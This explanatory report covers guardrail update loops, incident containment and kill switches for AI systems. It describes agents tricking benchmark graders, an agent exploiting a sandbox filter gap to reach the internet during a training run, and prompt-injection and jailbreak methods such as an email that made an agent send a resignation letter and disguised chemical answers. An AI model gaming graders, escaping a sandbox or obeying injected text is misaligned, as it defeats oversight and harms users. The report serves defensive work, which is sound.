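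The release decision depends on the F1 score, which combines the share of harmful messages that the guardrail catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. On a scale from 0 to 100, the rules are:

- **95 or more on the new threat, with no earlier threat down by more than 5 points:** the new version can be released.
- **Below 90 on the new threat:** SESG generates new data.
- **Any other result:** SESG runs a corrective stage of reinforcement learning, which penalises missed attacks more heavily than false alarms.

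If the second attempt also fails, staff take over.

Updates can reduce over-blocking as well as missed attacks. The original guardrail caught 43 per cent of harmful gambling requests and wrongly blocked 18 per cent of harmless messages in the same test. After the update, it caught 99 per cent and wrongly blocked 1.5 per cent. With role-play prompts, the update cut the share of harmless messages blocked from two-thirds to 1.7 per cent.

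Rebalancing contributed little to these gains. Training on all 4,000 samples gave almost the same score for role-play and about one point less for gambling. The main benefit of rebalancing is a smaller training set, which saves time in every later round. Some easy samples are still necessary, because leaving them all out lowered the score by about nine points on both threats.

The release rule does not limit false alarms directly. On a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless messages, a guardrail could score 95 while blocking 5 per cent of the harmless ones. The rule also compares each version only with the previous one, so small losses could add up over several rounds. That did not happen in the six rounds that Ming and colleagues describe. The classical Chinese score stayed above 95, and the guardrail improved slightly on five of six general benchmarks.

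The final version also scored between 92 and 97 on three sets of published jailbreaks not used in its training, which suggests that it had learned more than the wording of Sangfor's examples. But SESG handles only single requests and single exchanges, so it does not cover multi-turn attacks such as Crescendo.

### What the 16 hours leave out

A round usually takes about 16 hours, or 24 if it needs the corrective stage. Two of the six documented rounds did.

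| Step | Done by | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming the threat and preparing the examples | Staff | 2 |
| Generating the samples | AI agents | 5 |
| Validating and rebalancing them | AI agents | 3 |
| Retraining | Automated training | 6 |
| Corrective stage, if needed | Automated training | 8 |

Sangfor's staff previously took 40 to 90 hours per threat. Ming and colleagues say the new time is roughly a fifth of the old, but that is true only for the slowest manual cases. The new time of 16 to 24 hours is 40 to 60 per cent of the fastest manual time.

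In about two months, from April to June 2026, SESG closed 14 of 15 new threats. The one left open was an attack in a language with little training data, where the models that generate samples are weak. More than seven threats arrived each month, and the manual process could handle at most three or four, so the backlog would have kept growing. The extra capacity may therefore have mattered more than the hours saved on each threat.

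The saving has two possible causes, which the study does not separate. AI agents took over work that people used to do, such as labelling data and inspecting failures, which mostly reduces working time. Sangfor also joined the steps so that each starts when the previous one ends, which reduces waiting time. Most of the saving probably came from the agents, because the manual process usually needed several passes of labelling, training and inspection.

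Even so, hand-offs matter more as the steps get faster. Suppose Sangfor had the same agents but a person had to start each of the three automated steps, with an average wait of 12 hours each time. A 16-hour round would then take 52 hours, which is within the old manual range. A fair test of joining the tools would compare automatic and manual hand-offs using the same agents.

The 16 hours also exclude the beginning and end of the exposure window. When SESG finds a threat in live traffic, the count leaves out the time it takes for 30 similar conversations to accumulate. Ming and colleagues say the pace of updates now depends on how quickly threats surface and pass release review, but they report neither time. Customers may then need to install the new version.

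If the examples take ten days to accumulate and the review takes three, 65 hours of manual work in between brings the total to about 15.7 days. SESG makes that middle stage four times as fast, but this reduces the total by only 13 per cent, to 13.7 days.

Red-teamers could avoid much of the first wait by writing the examples themselves. The rapid-response results also suggest that a loop could start with far fewer than 30 examples, but a reviewer would then have less evidence for distinguishing a real threat from an attempt to poison the data.

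### Where a loop gets its warnings

A closed loop can learn only from detected failures. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) developed *AdaptiveGuard* with staff at Transurban, a toll-road operator that has its own customer-service assistant. The system relies on an automatic detector, without human confirmation. It measures how far each message is from the training data, and a message beyond a set distance triggers a small update to the guardrail.

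In a test with ten jailbreak methods, the detector found about 96 per cent of the attacks. The guardrail reached its best performance against a method after a median of two updates, each based on one prompt. Llama Guard needed a median of four when updated in the same way. After its updates, the guardrail still had an F1 score of 85 on ordinary prompts.

The detector's errors matter more when it can trigger updates without a person involved. The published figures imply that it also flagged about 3.5 per cent of ordinary prompts. In live traffic, where attacks are rare, most flagged messages would be harmless. The update experiment used only jailbreaks that the detector had correctly identified, so it does not show how false alarms would change the guardrail.

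Attacks that look ordinary cause the opposite problem. When Ming and colleagues tried AdaptiveGuard on Sangfor's six threats, the detector flagged neither of two kinds of misinformation, so no update started. AdaptiveGuard scored 19 and 70 on them, while SESG's latest version scored 99 on both. On the other four threats, the detector flagged only 20 to 60 per cent of the samples. The researchers gave AdaptiveGuard all the samples anyway, and it still scored lower than SESG. SESG is the researchers' own system, but the explanation for the missed misinformation is convincing, since the text was in plain language and had no unusual form. A polite question about a fund would probably get past such a detector too.

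*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a check on the model's replies to improve its check on users' messages. If the reply check catches an attack that the message check missed, the system adds the prompt to a list of known attacks, and the message check compares later messages with that list. This is shared context on a small scale, because the message check can use what the reply check found. The message check started with an empty list, and its detection rate rose from 3 to 80 per cent after about 90 attack prompts.

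The method worked well against attacks that reuse a template. It did worse against PAIR and a similar method called TAP, which rewrite each prompt so thoroughly that earlier examples do little to help detect new ones. The loop also depends on the quality of the reply check. Chang and colleagues tested the full system on jailbreaks that had worked against an unprotected model. The message check missed 13.7 per cent of them, and the reply check caught only about one in six of those, so the loop could not use the rest to update the guardrail.

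GuardrailAgent wrongly flagged 1.6 per cent of 1,000 harmless prompts, compared with 0.1 per cent for Llama Guard 4. GuardrailAgent also took nearly seven seconds on average to check a message, which is a long wait in a customer chat.

An organisation can also generate its own attacks instead of waiting for real ones. In *RvB*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had one AI agent write jailbreaks while another added rules to a guardrail in response. After four rounds, the guardrail stopped 45 per cent of the newest attacks, up from none at the start, and successful attacks took an average of 11 turns, up from 1.5. False alarms remained rare, and later versions of the guardrail also improved against the earlier attacks.

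The same guardrail stopped 99 and 100 per cent of the sampled prompts from two public jailbreak collections. The gap between those figures and 45 per cent suggests that testing on old attacks can greatly overstate how well a guardrail will resist an attacker who adapts to it. The paper's headline figure of 90 per cent comes from a separate experiment, in which the agents patched known flaws in a web application.

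### Sharing repairs between systems

Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, more directly tested the effect of sharing. They studied the programs that automatically grade AI agents in benchmarks. Fixing these graders is similar to fixing guardrails: an agent can earn full marks by tricking the grader, and someone has to block each trick without rejecting honest work.

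In their loop, a hacker agent looks for ways to trick the grader, and a fixer agent repairs it. A third agent, or a reference solution, then checks that the grader still accepts honest work. A shared defence pool lets a repair for one task spread to others that use the same grading software.

On KernelBench, a test of writing fast code for graphics processors, the success rate of publicly reported tricks fell from 62 per cent to zero. On 77 Terminal Bench tasks, which have less in common with each other, it fell from 50 to 39 per cent. The final grader for one KernelBench task included repairs from 13 other tasks and none from its own.

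The researchers also ran the KernelBench loop without the pool, and with a hacker agent that could not read the grader's code. The table gives the success rate of the reported tricks against each repaired grader.

| | Repairs kept separate | Repairs shared |
|---|---|---|
| Hacker could not read the grader's code | 52% | 6% |
| Hacker could read the grader's code | 2% | 0% |

Sharing repairs helped a lot when the hacker agent had little information, but hardly at all when it had the code. This is better evidence for shared context than Sangfor's time savings, because the main difference within each row is whether the repairs were shared. However, the comparison measures how many attacks succeed, not how long repairs take. KernelBench is also an easy case for sharing, because all its tasks use the same grader. The bank's main app and small-business app overlap similarly, since both use the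 same transaction lookup.

The pool spread bad repairs as well as good ones. To save time, the KernelBench run checked each repair against a single reference solution. The repairs disabled a standard way of submitting code that the reference solution never used, so the final grader rejected every honest solution in the test. A fixer agent found and corrected the fault, but later updates from the pool brought it back. After the researchers relaxed two of the defences, the grader accepted at least 92 per cent of honest solutions.

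On Terminal Bench, the check was more realistic because an agent tried to solve the task after every repair, but the share of honest solutions accepted still fell from 76 to 65 per cent. A bank that shares guardrail rules between products should therefore test each rule on each product's ordinary messages before accepting it.

### Developers' own loops

*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a model to find prompt injections against the AI agent in Atlas, a web browser where the agent can click and type for the user. The attacking model proposes an injection, a simulator runs the agent on it, and the attacking model receives a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions before trying again. This gives it an advantage over outside attackers, who cannot see the agent's reasoning.

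In one case, the attacking model wrote an email containing instructions to resign from the user's job. When the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive instead.

When the attacking model finds a new class of injection, OpenAI trains the agent to resist it. Staff also use the attack records to improve monitoring, the agent's standing instructions and other safeguards, and they feed techniques from real attackers into the same process. After finding one new class, OpenAI released a retrained agent to all Atlas users. A single red-team finding can therefore improve several defences, but OpenAI gives no repair times or success rates, so it is impossible to tell how much this process shortened the exposure window.

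Google describes a similar process for Gemini in Workspace, its office software. It starts by finding and cataloguing new attacks through internal and external programmes. According to a summary on daily.dev, Google then expands the attacks into synthetic data and retrains its classifiers on that data. It also uses fixed rules, such as cleaning up web addresses, and trains Gemini to ignore injected instructions. A tool called Simula increased data generation by 75 per cent, but more data does not necessarily make repairs faster.

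Google's earlier work also supports testing updates against adapted attacks. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) evaluates defences first against fixed attacks and then against attacks adapted to those defences. The Hacker News (2025) reports that adapted attacks made the baseline defences ineffective, and Google DeepMind concluded that every layer of a system needs its own protection.

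### Attacks that need a redesign

Some attacks succeed because the guardrail lacks the information needed to detect them. The bank's guardrail, for example, never received transfer descriptions, so training it to recognise instructions hidden there would achieve nothing until engineers added those descriptions to its input.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. An earlier guardrail had one classifier for prompts and another for replies. Red teamers got past it by scattering pieces of a forbidden question through a computer program and asking the model to reassemble them. They also had the model disguise its answers, for example by calling chemical reagents "food flavorings". The second classifier saw only the disguised reply, not the prompt that explained the code.

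Anthropic replaced its separate prompt and reply classifiers with one that reads both together. Serious vulnerabilities fell from 1.9 to 0.9 per 100,000 red-team queries, although the estimate for the new design rests on only two vulnerabilities. The new design also needed 50 per cent more computation. Engineers then added a lightweight first check that reuses calculations the main model has already made and sends only suspicious exchanges to the larger classifier. With this and other improvements, the final version needed 3.5 per cent as much computation as the original guardrail.

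From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran the final version in shadow mode, assessing live traffic without blocking anything. The final version would have refused 0.05 per cent of queries. The trial lasted more than 40 times as long as a 16-hour SESG round, though routine retraining may need a shorter trial than a new design. Unlike Sangfor's score thresholds, the trial measured refusals on real users' messages. Such a trial can be one stage of a gradual release.

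Red teamers also spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final version, making about 198,000 attempts. They found one serious vulnerability. None of them found a universal jailbreak (a technique that works on most of the forbidden questions in a subject) that got the model to answer all eight target questions in enough detail.

Anthropic tested these classifiers on requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where even one successful attack could be too many. Updating guardrails after successful attacks cannot prevent the first one. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that rapid response alone may be inadequate when a single answer can cause great harm. They expect it to work better when each failure does little damage or when an attacker needs a long series of exchanges. It may also work if people usually try a new jailbreak on minor requests first, because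 the developer can then learn the technique before anyone uses it for something dangerous.

The bank's fund recommendation fits those conditions reasonably well because each one does limited harm. Instructions for a weapon do not fit them, so the developer needs strong protection before release. Extensive red teaming provides some assurance but cannot guarantee that the protection will hold. While Anthropic was developing its guardrail, paid testers failed to find a complete universal jailbreak for an intermediate version, but experts outside the bounty programme later found several, using automated tools and considerable effort.

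## Containing a vulnerability before a fix exists

Sangfor's retraining loop takes at least 16 hours to update a guardrail, and a redesign like Anthropic's takes far longer. Until a fix is ready, an organisation can contain the vulnerability by making it harder to exploit, which usually makes the system less useful.

### What each measure stops

The table compares six common measures. The speeds are rough estimates for a service that the operator runs centrally, like the invented bank's assistant.

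| Measure | Speed | What it stops | What legitimate users lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow filter rule | Minutes to hours | Known wordings, in text the filter can see | Messages that happen to match the rule |
| Removing a tool or permission | Minutes, if it has its own switch | Every attack that needs the tool | Tasks that need the tool |
| Suspending accounts | Minutes per account | Attackers whom staff have identified | All access, for anyone suspended by mistake |
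| Disabling a feature | Minutes, if it has its own switch | Every attack through that feature | The feature |
| Returning to an earlier model | Minutes if the old version is ready, otherwise hours or days | Vulnerabilities that came with the newer model | Later improvements, including safer behaviour |
| Halting a job | Seconds to minutes | Any further output from the model in that job | Unfinished work |

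The bank's guardrail never receives transfer descriptions, so an emergency filter rule against the two-cent attack would have to check the assistant's replies. The rule could block any reply that combines a web link with a request to log in. An attacker could get around it by asking customers to phone a number instead.

Leaving the description field out of the transaction lookup blocks the attack however it is worded, because the model never sees the attacker's text. But the bank can do this in minutes only if its programmers have already built a switch for it. In *When the Playbook Breaks*, an article for the Cloud Security Alliance, Deloitte consultants Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues (2026) recommend a graduated set of measures for each AI system, including a way for staff to cut an agent's access to one connected service without redeploying the whole application. Without such a switch,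 the bank may have to choose between leaving the assistant vulnerable and turning it off.

Suspending accounts is awkward here because the malicious text appears in the victim's chat, while the attacker's account, which sent the two cents, may be at another bank. Going back to an earlier model probably wouldn't help either, since older models also follow instructions hidden in data and, as *JailMeter* found, are generally easier to jailbreak.

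Some containment measures suit particular system designs. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry project hosted by the standards body OASIS, published its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* in 2025. The framework recommends resetting the memory of an assistant that remembers earlier conversations, and quarantining suspect documents in a system that searches a document collection.

Containment can also destroy evidence. When OpenAI's responders rebuilt the package server in July, they wiped the agents' messages. The Coalition recommends copying the relevant data before containment, while Microsoft advises stopping the harm first and investigating in parallel. An organisation that automatically saves copies of its logs and settings can follow both recommendations, because it doesn't have to delay containment to make the copies.

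### The value of a partial block

A measure that lets some attacks through can still be very useful. In the fund example, a filter that blocked 80 per cent of attacks after the first day of the 17-day known window would leave the bank fully exposed for one day and one-fifth exposed for the other 16. If attacks arrive evenly, the equivalent time at full exposure is

1 + 0.2 × 16 = 4.2 days

A measure that starts after *d* days and blocks a fraction *b* of attacks leaves the equivalent of *d* + (1 − *b*)(*T* − *d*) days of full exposure in a window of *T* days. A filter that blocks 95 per cent of attacks but takes five days to build leaves 5.6 days, more than the cruder filter that starts on day 1. Using the cruder filter until the better one is ready leaves 2.4 days.

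In the earlier example where someone posted the method online, attacks jumped from two a day to 50 a day after ten days, and 370 got through in total. The 80 per cent filter reduces this to about 76. If attackers start rewording their messages once the method is public and the filter then blocks only 40 per cent, about 216 get through.

If a filter blocks 80 per cent of attempts, an attacker who makes five independent attempts has a 67 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Suspending accounts after two blocked messages would limit most attackers to two or three attempts, but it would also lock out some legitimate customers. If the filter wrongly blocks 1 per cent of harmless messages at random, about 1.7 per cent of customers who send 20 harmless messages would lose access.

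Whether to use a broader measure depends on what it costs. At the earlier rate of 20 attacks a day, the bank loses £1,000 a day. Suppose the filter saves £800 of that but costs £200 in calls from customers it wrongly blocks, leaving the bank £600 a day better off. Disabling the feature saves the full £1,000 but costs £1,600 in extra calls, so the bank ends up £600 a day worse off.

On these figures, disabling the feature becomes the better choice above 140 attacks a day. If rewording cuts the filter's success to 40 per cent, the threshold falls to about 47, which is below the 50 attacks a day after publication. The bank might therefore start with the filter and disable the feature once the method becomes public. This calculation gives money stolen from a customer the same weight as money spent on call-centre staff, which the customer may reasonably dispute.

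### What to decide beforehand

Staff can use these measures quickly only if they know how serious a finding is and who may act on it. Meghnagi and colleagues point to the severity scale in OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025). Responders rate an incident from 1 (low) to 4 (critical) in five categories:

- how well the AI system functions
- the integrity and confidentiality of data and intellectual property
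- availability
- reputation and finances
- the effort needed to repair the damage

The highest rating becomes the overall severity. This prevents four low ratings from offsetting a serious data leak, but it can also result in too many incidents being rated critical. If each category independently had a 10 per cent chance of a critical rating, 41 per cent of incidents would be critical overall. Prompt injection could be a particular problem, because a team might give every case the maximum repair rating on the ground that no complete fix exists. The bank would need to define the repair category by the work required to contain the finding and repair its effects.

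Meghnagi and colleagues also want severity ratings to reflect what the AI system could have reached, as well as what it did. In the bank's transfer example, a rating based on reach could have been critical on day 1 instead of day 5, because the attack could show any customer a false login request.

Each incident also needs a named owner. Meghnagi and colleagues count at least four natural owners of an AI incident: the security operations center, the AI platform team, the application's owner and the privacy or legal office. They warn that no one will respond if these roles haven't been settled. Microsoft recommends putting one person in command, with specialists available for technical advice.

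In the Coalition's sample division of duties, the incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, an engineer does it, and lawyers are consulted. Consulting a lawyer at three in the morning could take longer than the technical work, so the bank should say in advance whether the commander may act first and consult afterwards.

A junior employee can reasonably have the power to stop something if doing so is cheap and easy to reverse. On the figures above, an hour without the feature costs the bank about £67. If a real attack would do £2,000 of harm in that hour, turning the feature off makes sense whenever the alert has more than about a 3 per cent chance of being genuine. An on-call analyst should be able to do this without approval. Closing the whole app costs much more, so a senior manager might have to approve it. A written rule like this would also have made it clearer who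 could stop the run that OpenAI's on-call staff allowed to continue on June 27.

The rules should set deadlines for acknowledging an alert and deciding what to do, with a default action if nobody decides in time. Containment measures also need an expiry date, or they can remain for months after everyone has stopped working on the fix. When the date arrives, someone has to renew the measure and explain why the fix isn't ready.

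Staff should also practise using the switches. The Coalition recommends quarterly discussions of imagined attacks, along with drills in which teams contain an incident, restore the system and time themselves. For the bank, a rollback test would check that the earlier model still works with the current system prompt and account software.

Finally, someone has to retest the containment with the original attack and reworded versions of it. Meghnagi and colleagues recommend keeping a set of attacks and ordinary tasks to rerun after every repair, because changing a system prompt or guardrail can affect seemingly unrelated behaviour.

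### A playbook for prompt injection

A playbook is a written procedure for a particular type of incident. The Coalition for Secure AI publishes several in a format based on CACAO, an OASIS standard for procedures that software can read and partly run. Each playbook is a structured text file in which every step has a type, a description and the name of the step that follows. Its playbook for prompt injection works like this:

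| Step | Action | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Software scans user input, retrieved documents and the agent's settings for known attack templates | Check the result |
| Check the result | Was there an injection? | If yes, find the source; if no, end |
| Find the source | Did it come from the user, retrieved content or the agent's settings? | One of the three responses below |
| User input | Suspend the session and ask a person to review the prompts | Alert the SOC |
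| Retrieved content | Apply stricter checks, rank the document lower or remove text | Alert the SOC |
| Agent's settings | Take the agent offline and start a security review | Alert the SOC |
| Alert the SOC | Send details and a trace of the events | Record the incident |
| Record the incident | Add the full event to an internal register | End |

The bank's two-cent attack would fit the "retrieved content" branch. If the software recognised the instructions in the transfer description, it would remove them and alert the SOC. This puts containment before investigation, as Microsoft advises. If the attacker used new wording, the scan would find nothing and the playbook would end without alerting anyone.

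This playbook needs work before use, although the Coalition's announcement of the framework describes the playbooks as "immediately usable by security operations teams". Its type is "incident-response", which is not one of the eight CACAO playbook types that the framework lists. Its two branching steps have the type "decision", but the framework lists "if" and "switch" for this purpose. Software that enforces the standard would probably reject the playbook. Less strict software would have nothing to run, because none of the steps contains a command.

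The framework's playbook for poisoned training data is closer to the standard. One step runs a program that looks for anomalies, and another asks a person to review the scores. A step for the bank, written in the same way, might be:

```
"action--withhold-descriptions": {
  "type": "action",
  "name": "Withhold transfer descriptions",
  "commands": [
    {
      "type": "manual",
      "command": "Turn off the description field in both apps."
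    }
  ],
  "on_completion": "action--repeat-attack"
}
```

The last line directs the responder to a retest, which the Coalition's prompt injection playbook does not include. The playbook also lacks an owner, a deadline and a procedure for returning to normal, although other parts of the framework cover roles and recovery.

If the bank replaced "manual" with a command that software could run, the software could turn off the field within seconds of an alert. But an attacker could then send thousands of customers tiny transfers containing a well-known attack phrase, causing the software to turn off the field for everybody. To prevent this, the bank could let the software remove a single suspicious description but require a person to turn off the whole field.

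### NIST's guidance and Japan's AI-IRS

NIST's 2025 guide is much more general than a playbook. Nelson and colleagues organise their recommendations under the six functions of NIST's cybersecurity framework: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. The Coalition adds AI examples to each. For instance, deciding who may put a new model into production comes under Govern, and switching to a safe earlier version comes under Respond. A bank could follow NIST's recommendations and still have no instructions for handling a prompt injection, so it also needs something like the Coalition's playbooks.

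Japan's AI Safety Institute concentrates on the problem of stopping too much. Its *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) describes an AI Incident Response System, or AI-IRS, which is a conceptual framework and not a piece of software. It assesses an AI system by observability, meaning how far staff can follow its decisions, internal state and data, and controllability, meaning how far they can limit its effects. The combinations give four situations:

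| | Staff can control the system | Staff cannot control the system |
|---|---|---|
| **Staff can observe the system** | Staff can contain the fault quickly and narrowly | Staff recognise the fault but cannot intervene |
| **Staff cannot observe the system** | Staff stop too much because they cannot find the cause | Nobody is managing the incident |

If the bank could switch off the assistant but had no record of the data behind each reply, staff couldn't trace a false login request to a transfer description and might turn off the whole assistant. With the record, they could withhold only the description field. Shared context may therefore help mainly by letting staff disable less, even when it doesn't make containment faster.

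The AI Safety Institute also defines an AI incident more broadly than NIST defines a security incident. Its definition includes unexpected behaviour that departs from ethical norms or safety standards by more than an organisation or society will tolerate. The assistant's fund recommendation could therefore be an AI incident even if it broke no law or security policy.

One of the Institute's longer-term ideas is an AI "incident judge" that would infer the cause of an incident and decide how to limit its effects. This could speed up decisions, but a wrong judgement could cause an outage. The Institute plans to publish more detailed procedures later.

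### A test of GenAI-IRF

Tuscano and Pagna Disso describe GenAI-IRF, a framework for responding to incidents involving generative AI, in the *Journal of Cybersecurity and Privacy*. They identified six recurring types of incident and wrote a playbook that follows NIST's guidance and draws on OWASP's list of the ten main risks of language-model applications. They tested the framework through simulated incidents and expert reviews, with participants who included AI-security practitioners from universities, finance and technology companies.

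Agreement between raters was high, with a kappa of 0.88. Kappa measures how much more often people agree than they would by chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. If the raters were sorting incidents into the six types, and each type was equally common, they agreed about 90 per cent of the time. This is useful for hand-offs because two teams are less likely to argue about what kind of incident they have, though they can still agree on the wrong answer.

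The framework scored 86.4 out of 100 on the System Usability Scale, a ten-question survey on which an average product scores about 68. Tuscano and Pagna Disso also found that participants resolved incidents faster with the framework than with baseline procedures. But people in a simulation are usually available and ready to respond, so the faster resolution is better evidence about how long the work takes than about how long an incident waits for someone to start on it.

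### OpenAI's 35-second halt

OpenAI's *Control Room* reports that the company has built a system that tracks every research job that uses a model, including training, evaluation and data processing, and halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job.

凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026) describes a monitoring model that reads the reasoning and actions of the model under training and, depending on the risk, either alerts staff or pauses the job. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's ID to Control Room. When the job next requests model output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and rejects the request if it doesn't.

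The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache that temporarily stores earlier permission checks. OpenAI is trying to make the halt immediate. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until Control Room works again. This protects against an agent that disables the switch, but a fault in Control Room can also interrupt all of OpenAI's frontier research. Public services such as ChatGPT have separate arrangements.

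Once output stops, the agent can't decide on further actions, but programs it has already started on other machines may keep running. Any passwords it has copied elsewhere still work until someone changes them.

The 35 seconds also leave out the time people take to decide. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes an incident on September 20, before OpenAI announced Control Room. During a training run, an agent exploited a gap in its sandbox's network filter to send questions to an outside chatbot. An alert came about 12 minutes after the first successful query, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

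A faster switch might have saved little of that time or nearly all of it. If staff spent two hours deciding and half an hour shutting down the run, a 35-second halt would have saved less than half an hour. If they decided within ten minutes and then struggled to stop the run, it would have saved well over two hours. To find out which delay matters, an organisation should record the times of the alert, the acknowledgement, the decision, the order to stop and the last output.

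For some events, automatic stopping can remove the need for a person to decide whether to stop. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI's training jobs now stop automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. The failure on September 20 is a good reason to test the automatic stop regularly.

US lawmakers disagree about who should control such switches. Stan reports that the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system, while the AI Emergency Button Act would leave control with companies. A government order would add another decision before the halt. Stopping a public service may also be technically harder than stopping a research job, because large models run in many data centres, some of which the developer may not control.

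### Emergency changes that caused outages

Two outages in ordinary computer security show the danger of releasing protections too fast. On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent new detection rules to its security software on Windows computers. The rules referred to 21 inputs, but the software supplied only 20, and Windows crashed when the software tried to read the missing one. A bug in CrowdStrike's checking tool had let the faulty file through. The company released program updates in stages but sent detection rules like these to everyone at once, to protect customers quickly against new attacks.

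CrowdStrike withdrew the rules after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers had crashed. Many could not stay on long enough to receive the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand, which sometimes took several days. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights.

On December 5, 2025, Cloudflare, whose network carries and filters traffic for many websites, had an outage while its engineers were adding protection against a serious vulnerability in React, a widely used set of tools for building websites. They were gradually increasing how much of each request Cloudflare's firewall examined. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size, so they turned the tool off through a system that updates every server within seconds. On servers running an older version of Cloudflare's software, this triggered a bug that had gone unnoticed for years. The outage affected about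 28 per cent of Cloudflare's web traffic for around 25 minutes.

Cloudflare recovered sooner largely because its servers could still receive a correction. A bank that runs its assistant centrally is in a similar position, but a company that installs guardrails on customers' devices has more reason to fear an outage like CrowdStrike's.

Cloudflare's error is especially relevant to containment because the engineers were only turning something off, with a switch they had never used on that type of rule. Turning off the bank's description field might likewise cause customers to lose their transaction lists, if another part of the app expects every transfer to have a description. Testing the switch before an emergency could reveal the problem.

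### Staged release and when to skip it

In a staged release, an organisation gives a change to a small share of users, watches for problems, and then extends it to larger groups. If CrowdStrike had sent its rules to 1 per cent of the affected computers and stopped when they crashed, the fault would have hit about 85,000 machines instead of 8.5 million.

The bank could apply a new rule to 1 per cent of customers for an hour, then to 10 per cent for two hours, and then to everyone. It should assign customers to groups by account, because if the choice were random for each message, an attacker could keep trying until a message avoided the new rule.

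Trying the rule on a small group of customers first will reveal a crash but may miss a rise in false alarms. If the assistant receives 10,000 messages a day, 1 per cent of customers send only about four an hour. The bank can check for false alarms beforehand by running the rule on old messages. If it blocks none of 3,000 harmless ones, its false-alarm rate on similar messages is probably below 0.1 per cent. The check takes minutes, whereas Anthropic spent a month running its new guardrail in shadow mode.

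Staging leaves some customers unprotected for longer. With these stages, 99 per cent of customers wait one hour and 90 per cent wait another two, which is equivalent to leaving every customer exposed for about 2.8 hours. If the change stops every attack and attacks cost £1,000 a day, the delay costs about £116. Suppose the change also has a 1 in 50 chance of taking the whole app offline, at a cost of £20,000. The expected outage cost is then £400 if the change is released to everyone at once, but catching the fault in the first group reduces it to about £4.

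The bank should therefore stage the release in this case. Skipping the stages would be cheaper if attacks cost more than about £3,400 a day, and that threshold is lower for changes that rarely fail. The case for skipping is strongest when an attack is already doing serious harm and staff have recently tested both the change and a quick way to reverse it. Even in an emergency, staff usually have time to try the change on a test copy of the system.

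The bank can use the same method to lift the containment. The Coalition recommends restoring service in phases, with closer monitoring and approval from senior managers at important points. Once a fix passes its retests, the bank could first restore transfer descriptions for 1 per cent of customers. If the attack works again, staff can turn the field off for that group while the engineers rework the fix.

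## One platform, connected tools or independent controls

The invented bank can organise the tools that find, watch for and block attacks in three ways. It can buy them all from one supplier as a platform. It can choose a specialist product for each job and connect them through common data formats. Or it can keep the controls apart, with different suppliers, credentials and staff, so that a single failure doesn't disable them all.

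### One supplier's platform

In the earlier estimate, one of the bank's engineers spent five hours a week maintaining connections between tools. With a platform, the supplier does that work, and it can't blame another company if a new version of the scanner stops sending findings to the guardrail. A supplier that controls both products can also connect them more closely than its customers could, as WitnessAI does when its red-teaming tool updates its guardrail's rules. A bank with only two security engineers may reasonably care about these advantages most.

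Larger security companies have been buying firms that sell both automated red teaming and guardrails. Cisco bought Robust Intelligence in 2024, and in 2025 Check Point bought Lakera and F5 bought CalypsoAI. F5 now offers both kinds of tool under its own name.

In April 2025 Palo Alto Networks (2025) announced that it would buy Protect AI, an AI security firm, to protect customers' AI systems from development to live use. Jamison (2025) dates the completion to July 22. SecurityInfoWatch's *Palo Alto Networks Completes Acquisition of Protect AI* lists the combined companies' offerings, including model scanning, red teaming and protection of live systems. On October 28 Palo Alto Networks launched version 2.0 of its platform, Prisma AIRS, which it said completed the integration. That was 14 weeks after the purchase closed, so a customer who bought both companies' products in August would have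 had a single supplier before the products were fully integrated into one platform.

These purchases are good evidence that security companies expect customers to want a single supplier. They provide little evidence that findings then reach the right people sooner, because two products can share a price list and a login page without exchanging findings. Palo Alto Networks itself advises customers to choose products based on features that are already available. The bank could ask a supplier to demonstrate the connection by planting a vulnerability in a test assistant and timing how long the platform takes to block it.

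When a vendor buys a testing firm, customers can also lose an independent check on the vendor's products. If the bank had hired Protect AI in 2024 to test a Palo Alto guardrail, Palo Alto would have owned the tester from July 2025. Anhaia (2026) cites two more deals in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Semantic Conventions*: ClickHouse's purchase of the monitoring firm Langfuse and Cisco's plan to buy Galileo, a Langfuse competitor. Anhaia recommends recording data in a standard format so that it matters less who owns the tool.

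### Specialist tools and common formats

Specialist tools let the bank pick the best scanner and the best guardrail, and replace either one later. A common format reduces the work of first connecting the tools if there are more than three. If each of *n* tools has to read every other tool's records directly, the bank needs *n*(*n* − 1) translations. With a common format it needs 2*n*, one into the format and one out of it for each tool. Six tools then need 12 translations instead of 30. Three tools need six either way, but replacing one takes two new translations with a common format instead of four.

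Four widely used formats each cover part of a finding.

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. Each technique has a number, a description and a rating of whether it is feasible, demonstrated or in use by real attackers. In ATLAS, the two-cent attack counts as an indirect prompt injection (AML.T0051.001). If the red teamer's ticket had included that number, the SOC analyst would have had less reason to search the email logs.

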